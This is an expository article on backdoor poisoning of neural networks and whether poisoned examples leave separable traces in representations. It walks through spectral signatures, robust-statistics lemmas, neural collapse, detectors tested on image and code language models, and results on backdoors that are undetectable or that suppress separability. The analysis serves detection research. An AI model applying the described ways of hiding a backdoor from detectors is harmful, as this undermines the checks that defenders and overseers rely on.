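# Do successful backdoors always leave statistically separable traces in a model's representations?

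## Backdoor poisoning and what counts as a separable trace

A backdoor is a hidden behavior in a machine learning model. When an input contains a certain pattern or feature, called the trigger, the model gives an output chosen by an attacker. Otherwise it behaves normally. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration in which a traffic-sign model classified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a sticker or sticky note on them. The most common way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, in which the attacker alters or inserts some of the training examples without ever touching the model itself.

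*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), separates three situations by what the victim takes from a third party: a dataset, a training service or a finished model. A victim who takes only a dataset can inspect every example and control the training, while one who downloads a finished model never sees the examples. Defenses that search the training data for outliers therefore apply to the dataset case.

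### Planting a backdoor through the training data

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, has 5,000 small training photographs for each of ten labels. Suppose an attacker takes 500 photographs of airplanes, sets the same pixel in each to the same color, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. The "bird" label now covers 5,000 photographs of birds and 500 of marked airplanes. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studies this setting and introduced robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, to research on backdoors.

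Each of the 500 images is a poisoned example, "bird" is the target class, and the colored pixel is the trigger. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. The network can't use wings and fuselage to fit the 500 marked images, because thousands of unmarked airplanes have the same shapes and are labeled "airplane". The pixel is the simplest feature that sets the 500 apart, so the network learns to output "bird" when the pixel is present. Once the model is in use, the attacker can put the pixel on a new photograph of an airplane. That photograph is a triggered input, not a poisoned example, because the model never trained on it.

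The attacker wants the trigger to work and performance on ordinary inputs to hardly change. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call these goals effectiveness and imperceptibility in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. The usual measure of effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. In one of Tran and colleagues' runs with "bird" as the target class and 500 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 89.8%. Accuracy on unmarked test images was 92.3%, against 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 74.2%. There is no agreed threshold for calling a backdoor successful. Tran and colleagues use a threshold of about 90%, while Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) include only attacks above 80% in *SCR*, a comparison of nine detectors.

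The marked airplanes are mislabeled, which makes this a dirty-label attack. Anyone who looked through the "bird" images would notice the airplanes. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so the attacker would have to alter photographs of real birds. These are harder to spot by eye, but the attack is harder to carry out successfully because the network can fit those examples from the bird alone. Of the four clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues tried, three failed to reach 80% attack success on two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

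### The denominator of the poison rate

Li and colleagues define the poison rate as the poisoned share of the whole training set. For a detector that examines one label at a time, the relevant rate is the poisoned share of that label's examples, usually written ε. Khaddaj and colleagues, for instance, mark a random 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and give all 500 the same label. About 50 of them already had that label, so the label ends up with about 4,950 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, and ε is about 9%.

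More generally, if a dataset has K classes of equal size and a share α of the whole consists of poisoned examples with a single label, then

ε = αK / (1 + α(K − 1)),

which is close to αK as long as αK is small. In a clean-label attack the poisoned examples come out of the target class itself, and ε is exactly αK. Yang and colleagues report both figures for such attacks. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 10% of the target class; on CIFAR-100, 0.1% of the dataset is the same 10%; on Tiny ImageNet, with its 200 classes, 0.25% of the dataset is half the target class. An attack that sounds tiny can be a large minority in the place where a detector looks.

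There are two ways to calculate the poisoning rate within one label. Tran and colleagues divide by the clean examples only, so their tables list 500 marked airplanes added to 5,000 clean ones as "10%". Dividing by all 5,500 images gives 9.1%. The poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, can also matter separately from any rate. Khaddaj and colleagues note that about 100 poisoned examples have been enough to plant a backdoor on web-scale datasets.

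### Representations and the direction of greatest variance

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), and the trigger changes at most three of them. Images of birds differ far more than that in pose, background and light. When Tran and colleagues applied their detection method to the raw images, the signal was too weak to find.

They look inside the trained network instead. A neural network transforms its input layer by layer, and the activations at a chosen layer form a vector, the representation of that input. Later layers tend to keep the information that helps tell the labels apart. Running all 5,500 "bird" images through the network gives a cloud of 5,500 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The mean is the center of the cloud, and the covariance matrix Σ describes its shape. The variance of the points along a direction v, written as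 a vector of length one, is vᵀΣv. The direction of greatest variance is the v that maximizes this value. Projecting the cloud onto that direction reduces each image to a single number, its position along the line.

When poisoned and clean examples with the same label have different mean representations, the combined set has extra variance along the line joining the two means. The separation, Δ, is the difference between these means, and it is naturally measured relative to σ, the spread of the clean examples. The 500 airplanes shift the overall mean only one eleventh of the way toward their own mean, so they are hard to detect from the overall mean alone. But if Δ is large enough compared with σ, the direction of greatest variance turns toward the line joining the means, and a threshold along that direction can separate the two groups. This condition is called spectral separability.

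Tran and colleagues score each image by its squared distance from the mean along this direction, delete the highest-scoring images (1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples), and retrain the network. In the run above, this left 7 of the 500 poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to 1.5%, compared with the 1.2% of marked images that a network trained on clean data classifies as birds.

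### Where the trace might be

"Backdoors leave a trace" can be a claim about poisoned training examples, triggered inputs or the model's weights, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Poisoned examples leave a separable trace if the model's representations of the 500 airplanes can be told apart statistically from those of the 5,000 birds in the training data. A defender needs the training data to test for this, but that data contains hundreds of poisoned examples, so the test can use group statistics such as the mean and covariance.

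Triggered inputs arrive one at a time, after training. The defender can't estimate a covariance from a single input, so they need some record of what ordinary inputs look like or have to reason from the model itself. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as a game. The attacker may change the model in any way that leaves its output the same on almost all inputs. The defender then receives the model and one input, and must say whether that input activates the backdoor.

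For weights, the defender has a finished model and wants to know whether it differs from one that an honest process would have produced. Pichler and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from judging single inputs. The two problems differ because a backdoor need not come from the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes dishonest trainers who use the training data exactly as given and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. Their models respond to triggered inputs, but the training data contains no poisoned examples to find.

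### Who could detect it

The word "detectable" also varies in strength, and the most generous reading involves an ideal observer who knows exactly how clean and poisoned examples are distributed, trigger included. Someone shows this observer one example, which is clean or poisoned with equal odds. The best possible rule is to name whichever distribution makes the example more likely. How well it works depends on the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1. For distributions with densities p and q,

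TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx,

and this equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. The ideal observer errs with probability ½ − ½TV, which is a coin toss when the distance is 0 and no error at all when it is 1.

Suppose that positions along the line between the two means follow bell curves of equal spread σ. If the separation Δ is 2σ, the total variation distance is 0.68, and a threshold halfway between the means catches about 421 of the 500 marked airplanes but also flags 793 of the 5,000 birds. If Δ is 4σ, the distance is 0.95, and the halfway threshold catches 489 airplanes and flags 114 birds.

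An ideal observer can separate the raw images almost trivially by checking the one pixel. The claim that an ideal observer could tell the two groups apart is therefore easy to satisfy and gives a real defender little assurance. Denying it is a much stronger claim, because if the ideal observer can't separate the groups, no one can. Representations are computed from the images, so the total variation distance between two groups of representations can be smaller than the distance between the corresponding groups of images, but never larger.

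The claim that a particular statistic, such as position along the direction of greatest variance, can separate poisoned from clean examples is stronger than the claim that some difference exists. The share of poisoned examples that a detector flags, minus the share of clean examples it flags, is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions, but a detector's failure doesn't establish an upper bound. Yang and colleagues tested BAAT, a clean-label attack, with 500 poisoned examples among the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the target class. Poisoned and clean examples overlap in a two-dimensional plot of the representations. The detector FLARE found none of the 500 and flagged a fifth of the clean images instead. SPECTRE, a refinement of the spectral method, found 97% of the poisoned examples with almost no false alarms, so the representations did contain a separable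 trace that FLARE missed.

Yang and colleagues, however, gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned examples. The claim that matters in practice is that a defender can find the poisoned examples without knowing either of these or the trigger, and in feasible time, which in theoretical work means a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Yang and colleagues' own method, SCR, comes closer to supporting that claim. It needs 30 trusted clean images per class, rebuilds each representation as a weighted average of trusted ones with the same label, and looks for a direction shared by many of the differences between the original and rebuilt representations. On BAAT it found all 500 poisoned examples and flagged 2.4% of the clean images in the whole dataset. SCR deletes images only from labels it has already singled out. If it singled out only the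 target class, as in their worked example, the false alarms come to roughly 1,200 of that class's 4,500 clean images.

A theorem by Pichler and colleagues shows how much worse a defender who doesn't know the attack can do than an ideal observer, who has both the clean and the poisoned distribution. If only knowledge of the attack is missing and the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing whether a dataset is poisoned, even though the clean and poisoned distributions barely overlap. If the number of possible examples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. For images in CIFAR-10's format, keeping the error rate to 10% in all cases would take more than 10^3,697 examples. This is a worst case over every conceivable kind of data and attack, and Pichler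 and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific settings.

Detecting triggered inputs likewise depends on the observer. An observer who knows the trigger can look for it directly, while a run-time filter that uses a fixed statistic may miss it. For defenders who don't know the trigger, Christiano and colleagues show that detection can depend on computing time. With unlimited time, a defender can detect a randomly chosen trigger if the backdoor changes the model's output on a small enough share of inputs relative to the complexity of the class of models. Under cryptographic assumptions, no defender limited to feasible computing time can do this reliably for some classes of models.

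Someone who has both a model's weights and the trigger can try the trigger on the model. The relevant ideal observer therefore knows how honest and backdoored models are made, but not the secret in this particular one. A fixed test of the weights, such as measuring their spread in one layer, can miss a difference that another test would find. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in feasible time can distinguish the two kinds of model by more than a negligible margin, though a slower test might still succeed. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove the stronger result that, for a certain family of networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored weights is small, so no algorithm can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs.

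### The thesis and its critics

The thesis that successful backdoors leave separable traces was originally about poisoned training examples and what a given statistic can find. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies signals that predict the label. Because the trigger predicts the label strongly, they argue, its amplified signal separates poisoned examples from clean ones enough for robust statistics to detect them. Goldwasser and colleagues take such defenses as a sign that data poisoning will probably not be undetectable in their sense. Khaddaj and colleagues object that the argument assumes latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form distinct groups in representation space. They point out that a trigger can be an ordinary feature of the data, such as a hat, and that without further assumptions nothing distinguishes it from the other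 features a model learns. Another criticism is that an attack might succeed at a poison rate too low for any robust estimator to detect the poisoned examples. Tran and colleagues' guarantee does require more separation as the poison rate falls.

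## What a successful trigger must change in a representation

The case for separable traces starts from a fact that is hard to dispute: a trigger can't change a network's output without changing something inside the network. For the 500 marked airplanes among the "bird" images, the argument goes like this:

1. The network computes its output from the last representation and nothing else.
2. The trigger changes the output from "airplane" to "bird".
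3. So the trigger changes the last representation.
4. So the marked airplanes stand apart from the other images labeled "bird".

Steps 1 to 3 are sound, but they compare a marked airplane with an unmarked one. Step 4 compares the marked airplane with birds, which requires a separate premise.

### How far success moves an input

The final step of a standard classifier is linear. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write the last representation of an input x as h(x). The network gives each label c the score w_c·h(x) + b_c, where w_c and b_c are that label's weights and constant, and outputs the label with the highest score. Two inputs with the same last representation therefore get the same label, and step 3 relies only on this fact.

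The same formula gives a minimum size for the change. Suppose "airplane" beats "bird" by a margin m on an unmarked photograph x, and let x′ be the same photograph with the trigger. If "bird" wins on x′, then

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ > m / ‖w_bird − w_airplane‖.

The more confidently a network classifies a clean image, the further the trigger has to move the image's representation. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest single shift that would push every clean image in a reference set into the target class. In backdoored CIFAR-10 models, this shift correlated strongly, neuron by neuron, with the change that the real trigger produced. In the layer studied, real triggers seem to make roughly the change that a successful attack requires.

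The argument so far is about a single image with and without its trigger, but a defender who examines the training data doesn't have such pairs. They can only compare the marked airplanes with the 5,000 birds, and a trigger that moves an image away from the other airplanes could move it in among the birds. The argument is weaker still for a clean-label attack. The network can fit the poisoned examples without the trigger, so success on triggered airplanes doesn't mean the trigger must move those examples by any minimum amount.

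Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) state the missing premise in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They argue that clean and poisoned examples get the same label for different reasons, because the network finds bird features in a bird but airplane features plus a trigger in a marked airplane. This difference, they write, "should be evident in the network activations". That is a claim about what networks tend to learn, and it doesn't follow from the attack's success.

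### Two networks with full attack success

Step 4 can fail even when every earlier step holds, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the last representation has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the network outputs "bird" when h₁ + h₂ is above zero and "airplane" otherwise. Clean birds fill a disc of radius 1 around (2, 0), and unmarked airplanes fill a disc of the same size around (−2, 0). The spread σ is then 0.5 in every direction, and the network classifies every clean image correctly.

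In one network, the trigger has its own axis, h₂. It adds 4 to h₂ and doesn't change h₁, so marked airplanes fill a disc around (−2, 4). In another network, the earlier layers map marked airplanes into the same disc as the birds, around (2, 0).

| | Trigger on its own axis | Marked airplanes mapped onto birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of marked airplanes | (−2, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Distance from unmarked airplanes | 4 | 4 |
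| Attack success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Separation Δ from birds | 5.66 (11.3σ) | 0 |
| Greatest variance among images labeled "bird" | 2.89 | 0.25 |

When the trigger has its own axis, the direction of greatest variance runs from the birds to the marked airplanes, and a threshold along it separates the two groups without error. When the discs coincide, no direction separates the groups this way. If the images in both groups are also spread evenly over the disc, the total variation distance between the groups is zero, and even an ideal observer who sees only this layer has to guess which group an image belongs to.

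The trigger moves airplanes equally far in both networks and raises the score h₁ + h₂ by the same 4 units. The training loss is therefore identical, because it depends only on the scores. A successful backdoor and a good fit to the training data give no reason to expect one network over the other. If real networks resemble the separable one, it must be because of how training arrives at its solution.

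The overlap in the example is confined to one layer, since the raw images still differ by a pixel. Something similar happens in real networks under ordinary attacks. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) measured, at each layer, how closely triggered test inputs and clean test inputs of the target class pointed toward the center of that class. In a network trained on GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs, with a small square patch as the trigger, the two groups were similar at the last feature layer. The gap was widest a few layers earlier, where clean inputs had begun to approach the target class and triggered inputs had not.

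Chen and colleagues' detector splits last-layer activations into two clusters. In Jebreel and colleagues' tests, it caught 99.5% of patch-bearing inputs on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 31% of clean ones, and on GTSRB it caught only 0.3% of patch-bearing inputs. Their own detector, which uses the layers around the widest gap, caught nearly all of them on GTSRB and flagged 6% of clean inputs. The two benchmarks used different network architectures, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to the data alone. The results still show that a trace can be clear at one layer and almost undetectable by a standard detector at another.

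### Amplification of the trigger's signal

Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the trigger's signal enough to make it separable, which they present as an intuition supported by experiments. They write that anyone building an undetectable attack would have to rule out spectral signatures or show that backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, never creates them.

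Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a version of amplification that can be worked out exactly. Their model is a single neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

which they train to separate two bell-shaped clouds of points after an attacker has shifted some points of one cloud along a trigger direction v and changed their labels. The vector u is the feature that the neuron computes, and β is the weight it gives that feature. If u is at right angles to the trigger, the best value of β is exactly zero, because the feature carries no information about which points are poisoned. A random u that stays fixed during training is almost as useless in high dimensions. When training can change u, it turns toward the trigger: under gradient descent, the learned direction kept between 60% and 95% of the largest possible overlap with it.

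This supports the idea that training creates a feature for the trigger. It doesn't show whether that feature keeps its own axis in the last representation of a deep network, because the model studied has no later layers that could merge the poisoned points with the target class. The two-dimensional example is ambiguous in the same way, since both networks amplify the trigger's effect on the score from one pixel to 4 units, but only one separates the poisoned examples.

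*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives a more specific account of amplification, in which the features of the original class remain in the representation and the trigger's signal becomes strong enough to outweigh them. A marked airplane still has its wings and fuselage, which count toward "airplane", so the network needs an exceptionally strong trigger signal to classify it as "bird". This corresponds to the network with the trigger on its own axis, where h₁ stays at −2 and h₂ must offset it.

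If amplification explains the separation, the separation should be greater in learned layers than in raw pixels, as Tran and colleagues found. It should also depend on how much contrary evidence the trigger has to overcome. Amplification should fail to produce separation when there is little such evidence, as in a clean-label attack, or when later layers discard the evidence after the trigger has outweighed it. Training should also do little to amplify a trigger that predicts the label only weakly.

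Separation can also be lost when clean examples in the target class vary so much that the trigger's signal no longer stands out. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and adding automobile images that carried the trigger and the "pets" label. Attack success rates were between about 90% and 99.7% before removal, and their method still removed every poisoned example in all eight runs. The test is fairly easy, though, because cats and dogs may still be far more alike than either is to a car.

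### A separate shortcut

In Qi and colleagues' other explanation, the network learns two nearly unrelated tasks. It learns to recognize birds by their normal features, and it learns to output "bird" whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the image. The second task is a shortcut, a simple pattern that fits the labels without using the features people would use. If the tasks share no features, nothing in training pushes their representations together.

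In the example, a network that ignored the airplane features of a marked image might place it around (0, 2) instead of (−2, 4). The score would still be 2 and the attack would still succeed every time. The separation from the birds would be 2.83, or 5.7σ, which is half what it was but still more than enough to tell the two groups apart.

The two explanations also make different predictions about marked images from different classes. Marked airplanes and marked cats should have separate representations if the trigger only outweighs their original features, since those features survive, but their representations should be close together if the network uses a shortcut. The shortcut explanation should fail when the trigger is closely tied to the features the network normally uses to recognize the target class, because detecting the trigger and recognizing the class would then overlap.

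In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) plotted the representations of triggered CIFAR-10 images from all nine non-target classes in a model with a poison fraction of 1%. They fell into one region, more compact than those of the clean classes, as the shortcut explanation predicts. But the region lay close to the target class, which the shortcut explanation doesn't account for. The plots are two-dimensional, and Granziol doesn't measure how far the region still is from the clean target class.

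Qi and colleagues call the two explanations heuristic and complementary, and both could partly apply to the same network. They report that separation is pervasive in standard attacks, but they also built attacks that suppressed it while keeping a high attack success rate. The explanations therefore describe what training tends to produce rather than what every backdoor requires.

### Neural collapse

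Training also has a well-documented tendency to produce the opposite effect. Practitioners usually keep training an image classifier after it fits every training label, and the loss keeps falling. Papyan and colleagues call this the terminal phase of training. During this phase, the last-layer representations of all training examples with the same label move toward their mean, which they named neural collapse.

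Three other regularities appear alongside it. The class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two of them when there are ten classes. The output weights line up with the class means, and the network chooses the label whose mean is nearest. Papyan and colleagues found this pattern with three network designs on seven image datasets that they had not poisoned.

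Collapse follows the label in the training data, so complete collapse would put a marked airplane labeled "bird" on the same point as the real birds. Granziol makes this argument, and his plots fit it. On this view, the longer a network trains, the closer it comes to the inseparable network in the example.

However, networks approach complete collapse without reaching it. A detector depends on the ratio of Δ to σ, and both can shrink together. If every representation moved a thousand times closer to its class mean, that ratio would not change.

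Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested what structure survives when representations collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 labels into five, putting birds with horses and airplanes with dogs, for example, and trained a network until its representations had collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures. They then split each cluster in two, using a clustering method that had no access to the original labels. A linear classifier trained on the recovered labels reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about what the same network achieves when trained with all ten labels. The structure within each cluster was still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

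So two visibly different groups can share a label and remain separable even when their representations collapse almost to a point. Poisoned examples are harder to separate. The two groups in this experiment were equally large and differed in shape, color and background, but a poisoned group may be a tenth of its class or less, and in a clean-label attack the trigger may be the main thing that distinguishes it.

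Some evidence suggests that backdoors also interfere with collapse itself. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), Gu, Javidi and colleagues compared clean and backdoored networks on a standard measure of the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. On GTSRB it was 0.157 for a clean network and between 1.35 and 5.06 for poisoned ones, rising with the share of the training data that was poisoned. They saw no significant difference on CIFAR-10, and their CIFAR-100 figures are nearly equal. Poisoned examples that stayed separate from clean ones would increase the spread, but the measure averages over all classes and can't locate the source. The GTSRB result is also somewhat at odds with Jebreel and colleagues' finding that triggered and clean inputs look alike in the last feature layer on the same benchmark. Collapse therefore doesn't fully explain where separation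 disappears.

### Spectral probing of collapsed models

In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) measured detection and collapse together in latent-reasoning models, which are language models that reason by feeding their internal vectors back into themselves instead of writing out intermediate steps. Parekh reports results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

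On a set of true-or-false logic questions, a spectral probe, which scores inputs along the direction of greatest variation, reached an AUC of 0.992 on a model that Parekh describes as partly converged. On a fully collapsed model, its AUC was only 0.587. Parekh's explanation is that the direction of greatest variation had come to follow the difference between "true" and "false" answers instead of the trigger. Another probe used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each vector from a small number of learned features, and treated a large rebuilding error as suspicious. It reached an AUC of 0.985 on the collapsed model.

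The comparison is less tidy than those three figures suggest:

- The 0.992 and the 0.587 come from two separately trained models, with 5% and 10% of the training examples poisoned. They aren't two stages in the training of one model.
- The partly converged model already had an attack success rate of 99.5%, against 100% for the other.
- The 0.985 is for the best single reasoning step. Over the whole sequence of steps, the sparse autoencoder reached 0.821, which is the figure to set against 0.587.
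- A model trained on multiple-choice questions was more tightly collapsed still, and the spectral probe reached 0.931 on it.

Whether spectral detection works depends on what the direction of greatest variation captures, as well as on collapse. Attack success was almost the same in the two true-or-false models, but the spectral result was nearly perfect in one and poor in the other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that success by itself produces a spectral trace. Both models' representations still contained the information needed to tell triggered inputs from clean ones, since a linear classifier given the correct labels separated them perfectly in each model.

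Parekh's setting also differs from the case of the 500 marked airplanes. The attacker controls the whole training process, and the probes compare triggered inputs with clean inputs in general, not poisoned training examples with clean ones that have the same label.

Parekh also states a proposition about detectability for models with a linear output layer. If such a model's attack success rate and clean accuracy are both above zero, the difference between the output weights of the attacker's answer and those of the other answer is a direction that separates at least one triggered input from at least one clean input. This is because the attacker's answer scores higher on some triggered input and the other answer scores higher on some clean input, so the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the answers.

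Any two inputs that a linear output layer classifies differently satisfy the same condition, with or without a backdoor. The proposition holds in both networks of the two-dimensional example, including the one where marked airplanes and birds coincide, because its clean input can be an unmarked airplane. It restates step 3 of the argument. To establish step 4, a guarantee would have to compare the poisoned examples with clean examples of the target class and put a lower bound on Δ relative to their spread.

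## The robust-statistics condition for finding poisoned examples

A result from robust statistics guarantees that poisoned examples can be distinguished from clean examples with the same label if the separation Δ between the two groups' representations is large enough. The result assumes this separation and does not show that a successful attack produces it. Tran and colleagues prove a version that specifies how large Δ must be for spectral separability, and they use it to justify their detection method, spectral signatures.

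### The spectral signatures algorithm

The defender needs the training data and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. The algorithm then has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all its examples at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract their mean from each one. The results form a centered matrix M with one row per example.
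4. Find the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction of greatest variance.
5. Give each example a score, the square of its centered representation's position along v.
6. Delete the highest-scoring examples with that label, 1.5 times as many as the upper bound.
7. Retrain the network from random weights on the remaining data.

In their algorithm, Tran and colleagues use ε for an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, but in their theory they use it for the share of examples that are poisoned. Here, ε always means the share.

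The defender doesn't know the target class, so the algorithm as written deletes examples from every label. With an upper bound of 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, it would delete 750 images from each of the ten labels, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 would be clean. Choosing the layer also partly involves trial and error. Tran and colleagues report results for a layer near the end of the network because, on average, the method removed the most poisoned images there.

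The method is still used, including on language models for code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) argue that a real defender is unlikely to know the poison rate, so they delete a fixed percentage of the data.

### Why a shifted mean increases the variance

The theory comes from the problem of estimating a distribution's mean after an adversary has replaced a share ε of the data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why checking the points one at a time doesn't work. In d dimensions, a typical point from a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in every direction lies about √d from the mean. In 4,096 dimensions that distance is 64, so an adversary can place an outlier 64 units from the mean without making it look unusual.

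Outliers are easier to detect if they all lie in the same direction. To move the overall mean by δ, a fraction ε of the points must lie about δ/ε away on average, which adds at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If 1% of the points move the mean by half a unit, they must be about 50 units away on average, and they add at least 25 to a variance that should be 1.

*Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, calls this general effect a "spectral signature." The notes also use the effect to conclude that if the clean data has bounded variance and the largest variance in the combined data is small, the outliers can't have moved the mean far.

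An estimator of the mean only has to detect what Diakonikolas and Kane call the "consequential outliers". A backdoor defender has to find poisoned examples whether or not they affect the mean. Suppose 1% of a class is poisoned and lies 5σ from the clean examples. The poison moves the mean by only 0.05σ and adds about 0.25σ² to the variance, which is harmless for estimating the mean. But the poisoned examples are still in the training set, and the network can learn the trigger from them.

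### The definition and the lemma

Let D be the distribution of clean representations with a given label, W the distribution of poisoned ones, and F = (1 − ε)D + εW the mixture that the defender sees. Let μ_F be the mean of F and v its direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t > 0 satisfies both

Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t ] < ε for X drawn from D, and

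Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t ] < ε for X drawn from W.

The fraction of clean examples beyond the threshold is less than ε, and so is the fraction of poisoned examples within it.

This condition is weaker than it may seem because the clean group is so much larger. With 5,000 birds and 500 marked airplanes, ε is 1/11, and the definition allows 454 birds beyond the threshold and 45 airplanes within it. If all 454 birds had higher scores than the airplanes, deleting the top 750 images would remove only 296 airplanes and leave 204. The definition alone therefore doesn't support Tran and colleagues' statement that deleting the top share ε essentially guarantees the removal of all the poison. Their statement holds if almost no clean examples cross the threshold, as with well-separated bell curves.

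A backdoor can survive a defense that removes most of the poisoned examples. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned and a defense removes 90% of the poisoned examples, about 1% of the remaining data is poisoned. Le and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for CodeBERT, a language model for program code, and all three kinds of trigger they tried reached a 100% attack success rate.

Tran and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 gives a sufficient condition for ε-spectral separability. Suppose that ε < 1/2 and that neither D nor W has variance above σ² in any direction. Then D and W are ε-spectrally separable if

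‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where Δ is the difference between the two means. In this lemma, σ has to cover the spread in the widest direction, which may have nothing to do with the direction of Δ.

### The proof

The proof begins with the covariance of the mixture. Its mean lies a share ε of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned mean, so the clean mean is ε‖Δ‖ from it and the poisoned mean is (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from it. Weighting the squares of these distances by the size of each group gives (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε), and therefore

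Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is the extra variance that comes from the two groups having different means. All of it lies along Δ.

The next step shows that v must point roughly along Δ. The variance of the mixture along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and the variance along v can't be smaller, because v is the direction of greatest variance. The spread within the two groups accounts for at most σ² of the variance along v, and the difference between the means has to supply the rest:

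ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩².

Rearranging gives ⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)). Under the lemma's condition, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so v is within about 35 degrees of the line joining the means. When ε is small, the means are at least about 2.2σ/√ε apart along v.

The final step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. With k = 1/√ε, at most a share ε of the clean examples lies more than σ/√ε from the clean mean along v. Setting the threshold at this distance gives

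t = ε|⟨v, Δ⟩| + σ/√ε.

A poisoned example can fall within the threshold only if it is at least (1 − 2ε)|⟨v, Δ⟩| − σ/√ε from the poisoned examples' mean. For ε up to about 5%, this distance is at least σ/√ε, so by Chebyshev's inequality at most a fraction ε of the poisoned examples are missed too.

Tran and colleagues' proof leaves out the factor 1 − 2ε in this last step. At a poison rate of 10%, correcting this raises the bound on the missed share from 10% to 17%, and restoring the 10% bound requires raising the constant from 6 to about 7.4. The lemma can also fail when ε is close to one half, because the two means are almost equally far from the overall mean and distance from it no longer distinguishes the groups. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary, and the correction doesn't change how the required separation grows as ε falls.

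The lemma describes whole distributions, but a defender has only finitely many examples. Tran and colleagues' version for n examples in d dimensions requires ε < 1/4, replaces the constant 6 with 10, and limits how far any representation can lie from its group's mean. It holds with probability at least 9/10 if n is at least some constant times d log n / ε. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), the representations have 4,096 dimensions. With 500 poisoned examples among 5,500, d log n / ε is about 390,000, roughly 70 times n. The proof doesn't specify the constant, but the guarantee probably doesn't cover a single CIFAR-10 class.

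### The separation required at low poison rates

The square root of the lemma's condition gives the required separation, √(6/ε) in units of σ. For comparison, the table also shows the separation at which the poison's extra variance, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², equals σ².

| Poison rate ε within the label | Poisoned examples alongside 5,000 clean ones | Separation required by the lemma | Separation at which the extra variance equals σ² |
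| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 556 | 7.7σ | 3.3σ |
| 1% | 51 | 24σ | 10σ |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77σ | 32σ |
| 0.01% | fewer than 1 | 245σ | 100σ |

Each hundredfold fall in the poison rate makes the required separation ten times larger. At a poison rate of 1%, the lemma requires a separation of 24σ, six times the 4σ at which an ideal observer already makes few mistakes telling two bell curves apart.

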